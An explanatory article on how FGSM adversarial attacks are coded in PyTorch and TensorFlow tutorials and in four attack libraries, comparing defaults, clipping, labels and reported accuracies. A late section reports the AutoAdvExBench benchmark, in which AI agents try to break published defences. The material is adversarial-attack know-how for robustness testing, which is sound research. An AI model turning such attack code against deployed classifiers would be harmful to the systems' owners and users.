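# Software implementations of the Fast Gradient Sign Method: CleverHans, Foolbox, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and torchattacks

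## What does FGSM code do, and how do the PyTorch and TensorFlow tutorials teach it?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "7". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a photograph of a panda in which each input value was shifted by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, then labelled the picture a gibbon.

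They made the picture with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, which most code now implements in this form:

x' = clip(x + ε·sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇x J lists how fast the loss changes as each input value rises, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down. Epsilon (ε) is the step size, and so the most that any input value may change. Clipping forces the result back into the valid input range. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the formula without clipping. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clipping as the way to keep the changed image valid in practice, for instance with pixel intensities between 0 and 255.

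### The code, step by step

In PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, the whole method fits in a short function:

```python
def fgsm(model, x, y, eps):
    x = x.clone().detach().requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model(x)                        # forward pass
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y)        # loss
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)     # gradient for the input
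    x_adv = x + eps * grad.sign()            # sign and step
    return x_adv.clamp(0, 1).detach()        # clip
```

A reader can work through these lines by hand with a model that has three inputs. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.8, and it predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 if it is negative. The input is x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its correct label is class 1, and ε is 0.1.

In the **forward pass**, the code runs the model on the unchanged input. A classifier normally returns logits, one raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, a single score s is enough, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into the probability of class 1. The toy model gives s = 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.8 = 0.2, which is a probability of 0.55 for class 1, so it classifies the input correctly by a small margin.

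**Loss.** Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the specified label. For the toy input, the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. In untargeted FGSM, the usual form, the attacker specifies the correct label and changes the input to try to raise the loss, accepting any wrong label that results. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label specifies that label instead and steps in the opposite direction to lower its loss.

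**Gradient.** FGSM keeps the weights fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input to make the loss larger. Training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights, which the optimiser changes to make the loss smaller. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, finds either gradient with about as much computation as a training step. For the toy model, the input gradient is −0.45 times the weights (2, −1, 3), or (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35), so raising x₂ or lowering x₁ or x₃ would increase the loss.

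**Sign.** The signs of those three numbers are (−1, +1, −1). FGSM discards the magnitudes, even though x₃ matters three times as much as x₂, because it measures a change by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change made to any one input value. Each input can therefore change by up to ε, and changing x₂ by less doesn't allow a larger change to x₃. If the loss is linear near x, a change η raises it by the sum of the products gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for input i. Each product is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, however small gᵢ is. The largest total rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

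**Step and clip.** Adding 0.1 times the signs gives the new input (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). All three values lie between 0 and 1, so the clip does nothing. If x₁ had started at 0.05, the step would have taken it to −0.05 and the clip would have brought it back to 0, half the intended move. Clipping affects the step very often in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because nearly all its pixels are pure black or pure white, and a black pixel that the step would darken stays unchanged.

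The code must then run a second forward pass to check whether the changed input is an adversarial example. The toy score is now 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.4, so the probability of class 1 is 0.40 and the label has flipped. The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3)).

Random changes of the same size are much less effective. If a coin toss chose the direction of each 0.1 step, only two of the eight possible combinations would push the toy score below zero, and a third would leave it at exactly zero. The gap widens quickly with more inputs, because random steps mostly cancel one another. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the sign step moves the score by ε·m·n, while ε stays fixed. The toy model has n = 3 and m = 2, so a step of 0.1 moves its score by 0.6. With the 784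 pixels of an MNIST digit and the same average weight, that step would move the score by about 157 before clipping. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up.

For a linear two-class model, the sign step is the worst change that ε allows, so if FGSM fails, every other change within that limit fails too. This happens on the toy model for any ε below 0.033. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the worst change for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, and a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large. A maxout network, one of the deeper models in their tests, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images at that ε.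 It classified the other 10.6% correctly, but a different change within the same limit might still have fooled it.

Researchers usually report results as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. FGSM may not find the worst possible change of a given size, so robust accuracy under FGSM can be higher than the model's accuracy against that worst change, but never lower.

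### The PyTorch tutorial

Many programmers meet FGSM in the official PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), which attacks a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. The tutorial dates from August 2018 and was last updated in January 2025. It presents FGSM as a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. The attacker's only goal is to make the model predict a wrong label.

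The attack function in the tutorial has three working lines, which take the sign of the gradient, add the step to the image and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Everything else is in a test function that goes through the 10,000 test images one at a time. For each image, the code marks the input as needing a gradient, runs the network and compares the prediction with the label. If the prediction is already wrong, the code skips the attack. Otherwise it computes the loss, runs backpropagation, changes the image and classifies it again.

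Skipped images still count as errors, since the code divides the number of images still classified correctly after the attack by all 10,000, which is the right denominator for robust accuracy. Dividing by only the initially correct images would instead measure how often the attack succeeds on those images, and the resulting accuracy would be slightly higher.

The network takes normalised inputs, so the data loader subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides by 0.3081. The code computes the gradient with respect to these normalised values, but it undoes the normalisation before taking the step and reapplies it before the second forward pass. This keeps both ε and the clip on the original scale from 0 to 1. The sign of the gradient is the same on both scales, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. Adapting the function without these two conversions changes the size of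 the attack.

The tutorial then repeats the test for seven values of ε. At ε = 0 the attack changes nothing, so the first line of output is the ordinary accuracy. In a copy of the page from February 2026, the accuracy is 99.12% at ε = 0, 87.43% at 0.1, 48.59% at 0.2 and 14.11% at 0.3.

Inkawhich's commentary does not match these numbers. According to the commentary, accuracy at ε = 0.2 is "25% lower" than at 0.15, but the printed drop is 22.5 percentage points. Accuracy is also supposed to reach chance level, 10% for ten digits, between 0.25 and 0.3, but the printed accuracy never falls to 10%. An older build of Inkawhich's tutorial explains the discrepancy.

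| ε | Older build | February 2026 copy | July 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.10% | 99.12% | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 94.26% | 96.05% | 96.30% |
| 0.1 | 85.10% | 87.43% | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 68.26% | 71.08% | 77.93% |
| 0.2 | 43.01% | 48.59% | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 20.82% | 27.18% | 32.54% |
| 0.3 | 8.69% | 14.11% | 16.54% |

In the older build, accuracy falls 25.3 points between 0.15 and 0.2, and it passes 10% as it drops from 20.82% to 8.69%. A third remark, that accuracy at 0.05 is about 4% below the starting point, also fits the older build, where the drop is 3.8 points, compared with 3.1 in February 2026. The older network had about 22,000 weights, compared with about 1.2 million in the current one, and it took pixels without normalisation. An earlier preview of Inkawhich's page has the same small network and the same sentences. So the commentary almost certainly describes the old model, and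 whoever replaced the network didn't update the text.

The July 2026 column is harder to explain. That copy of Inkawhich's page has the same text, code and date of last update as the February copy, but the accuracy at ε = 0.2 is 7.2 points higher. Chance is probably not the cause, because the code switches off dropout (the random silencing of units during training) and tests every image, so the shuffled order cannot affect the total. The most likely cause seems to be a different file of pretrained weights, although the page has no note about it. Anyone who quotes the tutorial's accuracies should give the date of the copy, and a reader whose own results differ by several points has not necessarily made a mistake.

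### The TensorFlow tutorial

TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* teaches the same formula with a bigger network but only one photograph, of a Labrador retriever. The network is MobileNetV2, a compact model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The code resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, rescales its pixel values to between −1 and 1, and hard-codes the correct label as class number 208.

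The TensorFlow tutorial uses a single function to compute the loss, the gradient and its sign. It calls this function once, multiplies the result by 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15, adds each product to the photograph and clips the values to between −1 and 1. One gradient is enough for all four images because the direction of the step does not depend on ε. This is harder to see in the PyTorch tutorial, which runs its full test again for every ε. The TensorFlow tutorial displays the four images with the network's top label and its confidence above each.

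The TensorFlow tutorial's inputs span a range of 2 instead of 1, so an ε of 0.1 is half as large there as in PyTorch's. On the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file, it is about 13 levels, compared with about 26 in the PyTorch tutorial.

The TensorFlow code calls `tape.watch(input_image)` so that it can compute a gradient with respect to the image. TensorFlow computes gradients from a record of operations called a tape, which keeps an operation only if at least one of its inputs is being watched. According to the documentation page TensorFlow's *tf.GradientTape*, the tape watches trainable variables automatically, but the programmer has to add ordinary tensors by hand. This default suits training, which needs gradients for the weights, stored as variables. FGSM needs the gradient for the input image, which is an ordinary tensor. An example in TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and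 automatic differentiation* asks for the gradient with respect to an unwatched constant and gets `None`. Without `tape.watch(input_image)`, the FGSM function would likewise have no gradient to take the sign of, and the program would stop with an error. PyTorch's equivalent is `data.requires_grad = True`, and forgetting it also causes an error, so the mistake is easy to notice.

The TensorFlow tutorial does not measure accuracy. It says that a larger ε makes the network easier to fool and the change easier to see. This is generally true, but four versions of one dog image illustrate the claim but don't prove it. The tutorial also defines adversarial examples as indistinguishable to the human eye, which fits less well at the larger values of ε. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial is more careful, saying that the changes start to show at ε = 0.15 on MNIST and are obvious at 0.3, though people can still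 read the digits.

### What the tutorials leave out

Both tutorials explain the central idea well, that the gradient computation used to train a model can also be used to change an input. A beginner can run either one in minutes. The PyTorch tutorial goes further by testing the model on a whole data set and plotting accuracy against ε, which is a much better habit to learn than looking at a single picture.

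Neither page contains code for a stronger attack. Inkawhich suggests that readers implement one from an attack and defence competition held at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. The TensorFlow tutorial refers them to a survey and to CleverHans, a library of attacks. The obvious next step would be projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the result back within the allowed ε range after each. It needs little more than a loop around the existing code. A tutorial from Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, does show FGSM and PGD side by side on small colour photographs, and includes measures of how well an attack works.

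Neither tutorial includes a defended model, which is, if anything, the larger gap. Both attack only undefended networks, so FGSM looks powerful every time. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that a network can be trained to resist it. They trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images, a procedure called adversarial training, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A student who ran the tutorial code on such a network would see the attack mostly fail and would have to work out why. TensorFlow covers adversarial training of an MNIST network in a separate tutorial.

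The tutorial code gives least help in explaining why accuracy stays high after an attack. High accuracy can mean that the model resists small changes or that the attack failed, perhaps because a gradient was zero or the step was on the wrong scale. The PyTorch curve is a partial safeguard, since accuracy that stays level as ε grows is a reason to suspect the attack. Neither tutorial compares FGSM with random noise of the same size or checks that the loss went up. In the toy model the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.91, and printing those two numbers would take one more line.

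## How did FGSM become the default baseline in attack libraries?

*cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) introduced the Python library CleverHans in October 2016. FGSM was its only attack, even though anyone who knows PyTorch can write FGSM in a few lines. Ian Goodfellow was also the first author of the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, so he helped create both the method and its first reference code.

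The two tutorials leave open whether high accuracy after an attack comes from a robust network or from weak attack code, and the argument for the library starts from this ambiguity. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel concluded that benchmarks made without a standard implementation are not comparable. If two teams run the same code with the same settings, a difference between their scores can't come from how they wrote the attack, though shared code does not remove the limits of a one-step attack.

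So that readers know which code was used, the CleverHans v0.1 report asks users to state the library version, the attack and its parameters. It includes a sample sentence in which a hypothetical model reaches 71.3% accuracy on a test set modified by FGSM at ε = 0.3. The README for version 4.0.0, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page, repeats the sentence and the 71.3% figure with a new version number. It also advises anyone comparing a result with an earlier publication to use the library version from that publication, even if a newer one exists.

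An error in a library's FGSM affects every score computed with it, and fixing the error makes old and new scores incomparable. CleverHans uses its version numbers to mark such fixes. Software projects often number releases as MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH and raise the major number only when a change would break users' programs. CleverHans also raises it when a bug fix changes benchmark numbers, even if every user's program still runs.

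CleverHans grew quickly and had eleven attacks by 18 June 2018, when a message on the developers' mailing list, *cleverhans dev* on Google Groups, announced that version 2.1.0 was complete. From the start, FGSM was also used in the library to generate images for adversarial training, so developers could use one function to both test and train a network.

### Three more libraries

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained in *Foolbox* that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework, and that implementations of the same attack differed in many details. Their library wrapped models from six frameworks, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet. Each wrapper returned predictions and gradients in a standard form, so one implementation of FGSM could attack models from all six. Foolbox began with more than 15 attacks.

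Foolbox also measured robustness differently from CleverHans, whose sample sentence reports accuracy at a fixed ε. Rauber and colleagues considered the smallest change that fools a model the most comparable measure, and defined robustness as the average size of that change over many inputs. Their FGSM computed the gradient once, then searched for the smallest ε that changed the label. For the three-input toy model above, it would return an ε just over 0.033.

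No practical attack is sure to find the smallest change that fools a model, so Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible on each input and keeping the smallest change found. Including FGSM does no harm, since its result is discarded if another attack finds a smaller change.

Foolbox's reporting list is longer than CleverHans's, and adds the set of inputs, the definition of success and the distance measure. Its versioning rule also differs slightly. A change that can affect benchmark results raises at least the minor version number, so scores from 3.3.3 and 3.3.4 should be comparable, while scores from 3.2 and 3.3 may not be.

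Supporting so many frameworks made the early Foolbox slow. It exchanged data with every framework through NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays that runs on the computer's main processor. Neural networks usually run on a graphics processor, so data had to travel back and forth, and much of the attack's own arithmetic ran on the slower main processor. *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) solved this with a translation layer that leaves the data where it is and passes each operation to the framework that holds it. The gradient was the hardest part, because the code for computing it differs so much between PyTorch and TensorFlow, as the two tutorials show. EagerPy wraps both versions in a single function that returns a value and its gradient. The developers then rewrote Foolbox from scratch on top of EagerPy, and *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) presented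 the result as version 3 for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer framework from Google.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), released in 2018, had a broader purpose. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn et al., 2018) describes a library for both researchers who benchmark attacks and defences and developers who deploy secure applications. The user wraps a model in a `Classifier` object and can add defences to it, such as JPEG compression of the input. The FGSM code gets the loss gradient from this object, so it works with any framework or defence the object contains. The object computes the gradient back through any defence, or approximates the gradient if the defence has none. The same call can attack a model with or without its defence, although a poor approximation would make the defence look better than it is.

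The interface came from an early release that, according to release notes copied by Safety CLI, made ART independent of any one framework. Version 1.0 added support for models other than neural networks. IBM Research explained in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a post about version 1.4, that its business users often have data in tables and use conventional models. FGSM is little help with some of these models. A decision tree, for example, has no useful gradient, so ART has a separate attack for it.

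By early 2020, several attack libraries were available. The survey *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) listed five: the three described so far, DEEPSEC and AdvBox. It counted only CleverHans and Foolbox as lacking defences, although CleverHans had offered adversarial training since 2016.

Later that year, *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) took the opposite approach and supported only PyTorch, so it needs no wrapper or translation layer. The user creates an attack with `atk = torchattacks.FGSM(model, eps=8/255)` and then calls `atk(images, labels)`, much as PyTorch users call a model. This simpler design assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, with any normalisation done inside the model, and that the model returns a single row of class scores for each image.

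### Why every library kept FGSM

Kim's list of attacks still opens with FGSM, although stronger attacks existed well before torchattacks. One reason is efficiency, which Nicolae and colleagues call FGSM's main advantage because the method needs one gradient evaluation and works directly on a batch of inputs. A seven-step PGD attack, a setting in several of Kim's code examples, needs seven gradient evaluations. The difference matters most in adversarial training, where the program must keep generating new adversarial examples as the weights change.

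FGSM is also unusually easy to specify, because it uses no random numbers and ε is its only main parameter. If the model is deterministic too, two correct implementations with the same loss, label and clipping should agree up to rounding error. PGD also has a step size and a number of steps, and usually a random starting point, so two correct programs can return slightly different images from the same input. FGSM is therefore a convenient first test for a new library or model wrapper. Its simplicity is also why CleverHans's sample sentence could describe an entire experiment in one line.

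FGSM may have stayed the default baseline mainly because so many other attacks contain it. The basic iterative method takes several small FGSM steps and keeps the total change within ε. CleverHans v2.1.0 implements it by calling its FGSM code repeatedly, so an error in that code would also affect the stronger attack. ART's developers describe both the basic iterative method and PGD as extensions of FGSM.

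Torchattacks shows the family most clearly, since eight of the nine attacks in Kim's report step along the sign of a gradient in their L-infinity form. The ninth, Carlini–Wagner, uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for a small change to the input. Of the eight, R+FGSM makes a random move before it computes the gradient, and MI-FGSM carries momentum over from earlier steps. FFGSM comes from research on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, and it combines a random start with a single step that can be larger than ε.

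FGSM remained the default baseline because it takes little compute and is reproducible, and because programmers needed its code for other attacks anyway. These reasons have little to do with how strong the attack is.

### The four projects in late 2026

The libraries overlap far more than they did at the start, since all four now work with PyTorch.

| Library | First report | Supported frameworks | Developed by |
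|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 (v4.0.0) | CleverHans Lab, University of Toronto |
| Foolbox | 2017 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX (v3.3.4) | Bethge's group, University of Tübingen, and contributors |
| ART | 2018 | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, MXNet and five others (v1.0.0) | IBM team, under the Linux Foundation's AI foundation |
| torchattacks | 2020 | PyTorch | Hoki Kim |

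CleverHans looks dormant. Ecosyste.ms statistics from 2025 show no commits in the preceding year, out of 2,476 in total, though the README still describes the library as under continual development. The latest release, 4.0.0, has a copyright line from 2021, and the maintainers list PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4 as their tested versions. Goodfellow and Papernot, who used to maintain the library, have handed it over to the Toronto lab.

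Foolbox is similarly dated. On 1 December 2026, the current release on PyPI was 3.3.4. The developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both nearly five years old, as their test versions, though they expect newer ones to work in general.

FGSM hasn't changed since 2014, so a reference implementation can go unedited and still give comparable results. Problems usually come from changes in the underlying framework. For example, CleverHans 4.0.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1, so anyone who wants to repeat an early result has to use the 3.1.0 code, which the project keeps in a separate folder, and find a working copy of the old framework.

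ART is more widely used and better maintained than CleverHans. In June 2026, pepy.tech listed 27,716 downloads of ART in the previous 30 days, while an older count by Ecosyste.ms gave CleverHans 1,707 in a month, even though the two projects have similar numbers of GitHub stars. Pepy.tech listed ART's latest version as 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, and OpenTrain recorded a change to its repository on 12 December 2025. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation, but IBM Research's project page describes IBM's own team as leading development.

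More than a third of ART downloads in the quarter before June 2026 were of versions other than 1.20.1, so "We used ART" is not enough to identify which code produced a result.

releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a vulnerability in ART rated 9.8 out of 10, which affects versions up to and including 1.20.1. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs on clusters of computers, loads model files without a safety setting, so a malicious file could run its own code. This is a serious risk for anyone who evaluates other people's model files through Kubeflow. FGSM is not the source of the problem, and calling it on a model already in memory does not involve that component.

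### FGSM as a test of the gradient

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave FGSM a newer role. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. It contains 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images changed by no more than 0.3 for MNIST or 8/255 for colour images. The attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

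General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows four steps, modelled on how a human expert would proceed. It gets the defended model to run, makes it differentiable, runs FGSM to check that the gradient is a useful direction for an attack, and then extends FGSM into an iterative attack such as PGD. The benchmark scores only the images from the last step.

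The table shows how many of the 51 real defences each model got through at each step.

| Model | Runs | Differentiable | FGSM works | PGD works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent had a differentiable model in 22 cases, but FGSM worked in only 13. In the other nine, the gradient was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. In one of them, the agent had wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that returned the sum of the input pixels as its gradient. That code runs without an error, but a single FGSM step can reveal that something is wrong with it and takes little compute.

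For most of the models, passing the FGSM check was a fairly good sign that PGD would succeed too, but only three of o1's nine FGSM successes carried over to PGD. Carlini and colleagues caution that judging the intermediate steps is partly subjective, so the middle columns are less reliable than the last. They attribute the late failures to gradients that can be used to take a step but don't lead towards an adversarial example, a problem the agents never managed to fix.

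Old code was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) raised the best result on real defences to 37% by combining several agents, while Claude Opus 4 alone reached 30%. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

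## Do the four libraries compute the same thing under the name FGSM?

The current versions of all four libraries can produce the same FGSM image if given the same ε, norm, label, loss and clipping range. But their default settings differ, and Foolbox 1 and 2 used the name FGSM for a search over many step sizes.

| Library and version | Name in code | Default ε | Norms | Label if none given | Input range and clipping | Targeted mode | Returns |
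|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans v2.1.0 | `FastGradientMethod` | 0.3 | L-infinity, L1, L2 | Model's prediction | Any range; clips only on request | `y_target` | Images |
| CleverHans v4, PyTorch | `fast_gradient_method` | None; required | L-infinity, L1, L2; required | Model's prediction | Any range; clips only on request | `targeted=True`, target in `y` | Images |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | `FGSM`, alias of `GradientSignAttack` | None; tries up to 1,000 steps from 0 to 1 | L-infinity step | Labels required | Range set in model wrapper | `criterion` setting | Fooling images, or NaN on failure |
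| Foolbox 3 | `FGSM`, alias of `LinfFastGradientAttack` | None; given in each call | L-infinity (L2 version is `FGM`) | Labels required | Range set in model wrapper | Not documented for FGSM | Raw images, clipped images, success flags |
| ART 1.x | `FastGradientMethod` | 0.3 | L-infinity, L1, L2 | Model's prediction | Range set in model wrapper; no clipping without it | `targeted=True` | Images |
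| torchattacks | `FGSM` | 8/255 | L-infinity | Labels required | 0 to 1; always clips | Mode of the attack object | Images |

### The sign and the norm

The formula in CleverHans's technical report differs from the one in its code. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives FGSM as the input plus ε times the gradient, without the sign function. On the three-input toy model, whose loss gradient is (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35), that equation with ε = 0.1 would move the third value by 0.135, beyond the limit, and the second by only 0.045.

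Without the sign, the step would also shrink as the model became more confident. In the toy model, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If that probability were 99.9%, no input value would move by more than 0.0003. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss averages over the batch by default, so a batch of 100 images would make the step another hundred times smaller.

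The code does apply the sign, so anyone who reimplements FGSM from the printed equation will get a different attack from the one in the library. In *How do I evaluate tf.sign(grad)*, a November 2018 post to the developers' mailing list, a user listed as ephi... asked about that expression in the library's attack file. Goodfellow replied with code that takes the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The momentum attack in v2.1.0 also takes the sign when the norm is L-infinity.

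The class is called `FastGradientMethod` because it generalises FGSM to two other norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The best step depends on the norm. IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py* contains a function, `optimize_linear`, that finds the best change to a linear function within a given norm limit. For the toy model and ε = 0.1, the solutions are:

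| Norm | Change to (x₁, x₂, x₃) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.100, +0.100, −0.100) | −0.40 |
| L2 | (−0.053, +0.027, −0.080) | −0.17 |
| L1 | (0, 0, −0.100) | −0.10 |

Even "L1 with ε = 0.1" doesn't fully specify an attack. The L1 attack changes only the input with the largest gradient, by the full ε, while the momentum attack in CleverHans v2.1.0 scales the entire gradient so that the absolute changes add up to the step size. A single momentum step of 0.1 would lower the toy score only to −0.03.

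An ε that suits one norm is usually wrong for another. An L-infinity step of 0.3 on all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 8.4 before clipping. If someone switches `FastGradientMethod` to L2 and leaves ε at 0.3, the perturbation's L2 norm is 28 times smaller, so high accuracy under the attack would be unsurprising.

### Default ε and clipping

The default perturbation size in CleverHans v2.1.0 is 0.3, nearly ten times the Torchattacks default of 8/255, or about 0.031. On the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file, these are about 77 and 8 levels. The larger value is common for MNIST and the smaller for colour photographs, but neither library adjusts its default to the data.

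The default ε also changes between releases. Code published by Snyk, a software security company, includes an older torchattacks FGSM with a default of 0.007, the value from the panda picture. A script that never set ε would use a value about 4.5 times larger after an update.

The later PyTorch version of CleverHans avoids this problem. It is a function instead of a class, and the user must supply both ε and the norm. IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* (2025) reproduces an adapted copy of it. Omitting ε causes an error there, whereas the v2.1.0 class defaults to 0.3. If a user of v2.1.0 writes `epsilon=0.1` instead of `eps=0.1`, the `generate` method ignores it without a warning and uses 0.3. The related `generate_np` method, which returns a NumPy array, does issue a warning.

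Neither CleverHans version clips the image unless the user sets the limits. With the v2.1.0 defaults, a black MNIST pixel can go down to −0.3, which no ordinary image file can store. The same attack in torchattacks would leave that pixel at 0, because torchattacks always clips to between 0 and 1. The two libraries can therefore send different images to the model even with the same ε. The PyTorch function copied by IRT SystemX raises an error if the user sets only one of the two limits. It can also check that the original inputs lie within the limits, but this check is off by default.

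Foolbox and ART take the valid range from the object that wraps the model. In the Foolbox 3 README, Rauber and colleagues create this wrapper with `bounds=(0, 1)`. ART's equivalent setting is `clip_values`, and two tests in older ART code reproduced by Snyk show its effect. Both attack a classifier of iris flowers whose inputs are four measurements, not pixels. With clip values in the wrapper and ε = 0.1, every changed input must lie between 0 and 1. Without clip values and with ε = 1, the test passes only if some values fall below 0 and others rise above 1. Optional clipping makes sense for a library that also handles tabular data, where 0 and 1 may not be natural limits.

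A later TensorFlow version of CleverHans adds a `clip_grad` option, which is off by default. According to CleverHans' *attacks module*, it ignores the gradient wherever an input value is already at its limit and the step would push it further out. For FGSM, this doesn't change the final image, because clipping would undo those moves anyway. It can strengthen an L2 attack, because the other input values get the share of the step that clipping would have wasted.

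### Labels, targets and losses

The libraries differ in where they get the label for the loss. Torchattacks and Foolbox require the user to pass labels. In v2.1.0, CleverHans uses the model's own prediction unless the user supplies a label. The documented reason is to avoid label leaking, in which an attack computed from the true label leaves traces of that label in the changed image. ART also uses the model's prediction, so its tests can call `generate(x_test)` without labels.

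Using the predicted label instead of the true label makes no difference on images that the model classifies correctly, because the two labels are the same. On a misclassified image, it can push the input toward the correct class. Suppose the toy model gives a class 1 input a score of −0.1 and so wrongly predicts class 0. With ε = 0.1 and the predicted label, FGSM raises the score to 0.5, which corrects the mistake. With the true label, it lowers the score to −0.7. Attacking the whole test set with predicted labels can therefore give a higher robust accuracy than attacking it with true labels, for the same model and ε.

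The interfaces for targeted attacks also differ. CleverHans v2.1.0 has separate arguments for the true label and the target, and raises an error if the user sets both. The PyTorch function has one label argument, `y`, and a switch called `targeted`. In the copy from IRT SystemX, turning on the switch without passing `y` makes the current prediction the target, so the attack perturbs the input to raise the model's confidence in that prediction. The code raises no error, and the measured accuracy under attack would be misleadingly high.

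In Foolbox 3, a criterion object defines when an attack has succeeded. SecML, a Python library for machine learning security, passes Foolbox one criterion for attacks that seek any wrong label and another for attacks that seek a chosen label. The documentation for Foolbox's FGSM doesn't state whether the attack accepts a target label, so anyone who needs a targeted attack would need to test this first.

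The loss function is a less visible difference. Torchattacks always uses cross-entropy. In *Torch implemantation of the fast gradient method* on GitHub, a CleverHans user pointed out that the PyTorch version also always used cross-entropy, while the TensorFlow 2 version let the user choose. A maintainer agreed that the PyTorch version should offer the choice too, and a contributor submitted a fix. In ART, the user passes the loss function to the PyTorch model wrapper, not to the attack, so a record of the attack's arguments would not include it.

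CleverHans also changed how it interprets the output of an ordinary function passed as the model. Version 2.1.0 treats the output as probabilities, but the PyTorch version treats it as logits, so the same function can't serve as the model in both.

### Foolbox's search for the smallest step

FGSM in Foolbox 2.3.0 still searches for the smallest ε that produces an adversarial example, as the library's first version did. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the code by default tries up to 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1, in increasing order, and stops at the first that works.

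An ε just over 0.033 is enough to fool the toy model. A search that raises ε in steps of 0.001 stops at 0.034 and returns (0.466, 0.534, 0.466), while a library with a fixed ε of 0.1 returns (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Both images come from FGSM and fool the model, but only the search finds the smallest ε that works, to within 0.001.

Classifying the images from this search doesn't measure robust accuracy. Foolbox's *Examples*, for version 2.4.0, runs FGSM on 16 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Accuracy is 93.75% before the attack and 0% on the returned images, because every image that the search returns as a success fools the model. A much more robust network would also score 0%, but the changes to the images would be larger.

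This calculation can also count failed attacks as successes. If no step fools the model, Foolbox 2.4.0 returns an image filled with NaN ("not a number"). A network given NaN values will normally output NaN for every class. NumPy's `argmax` then returns the first class, and the program counts the image as misclassified unless that class is correct.

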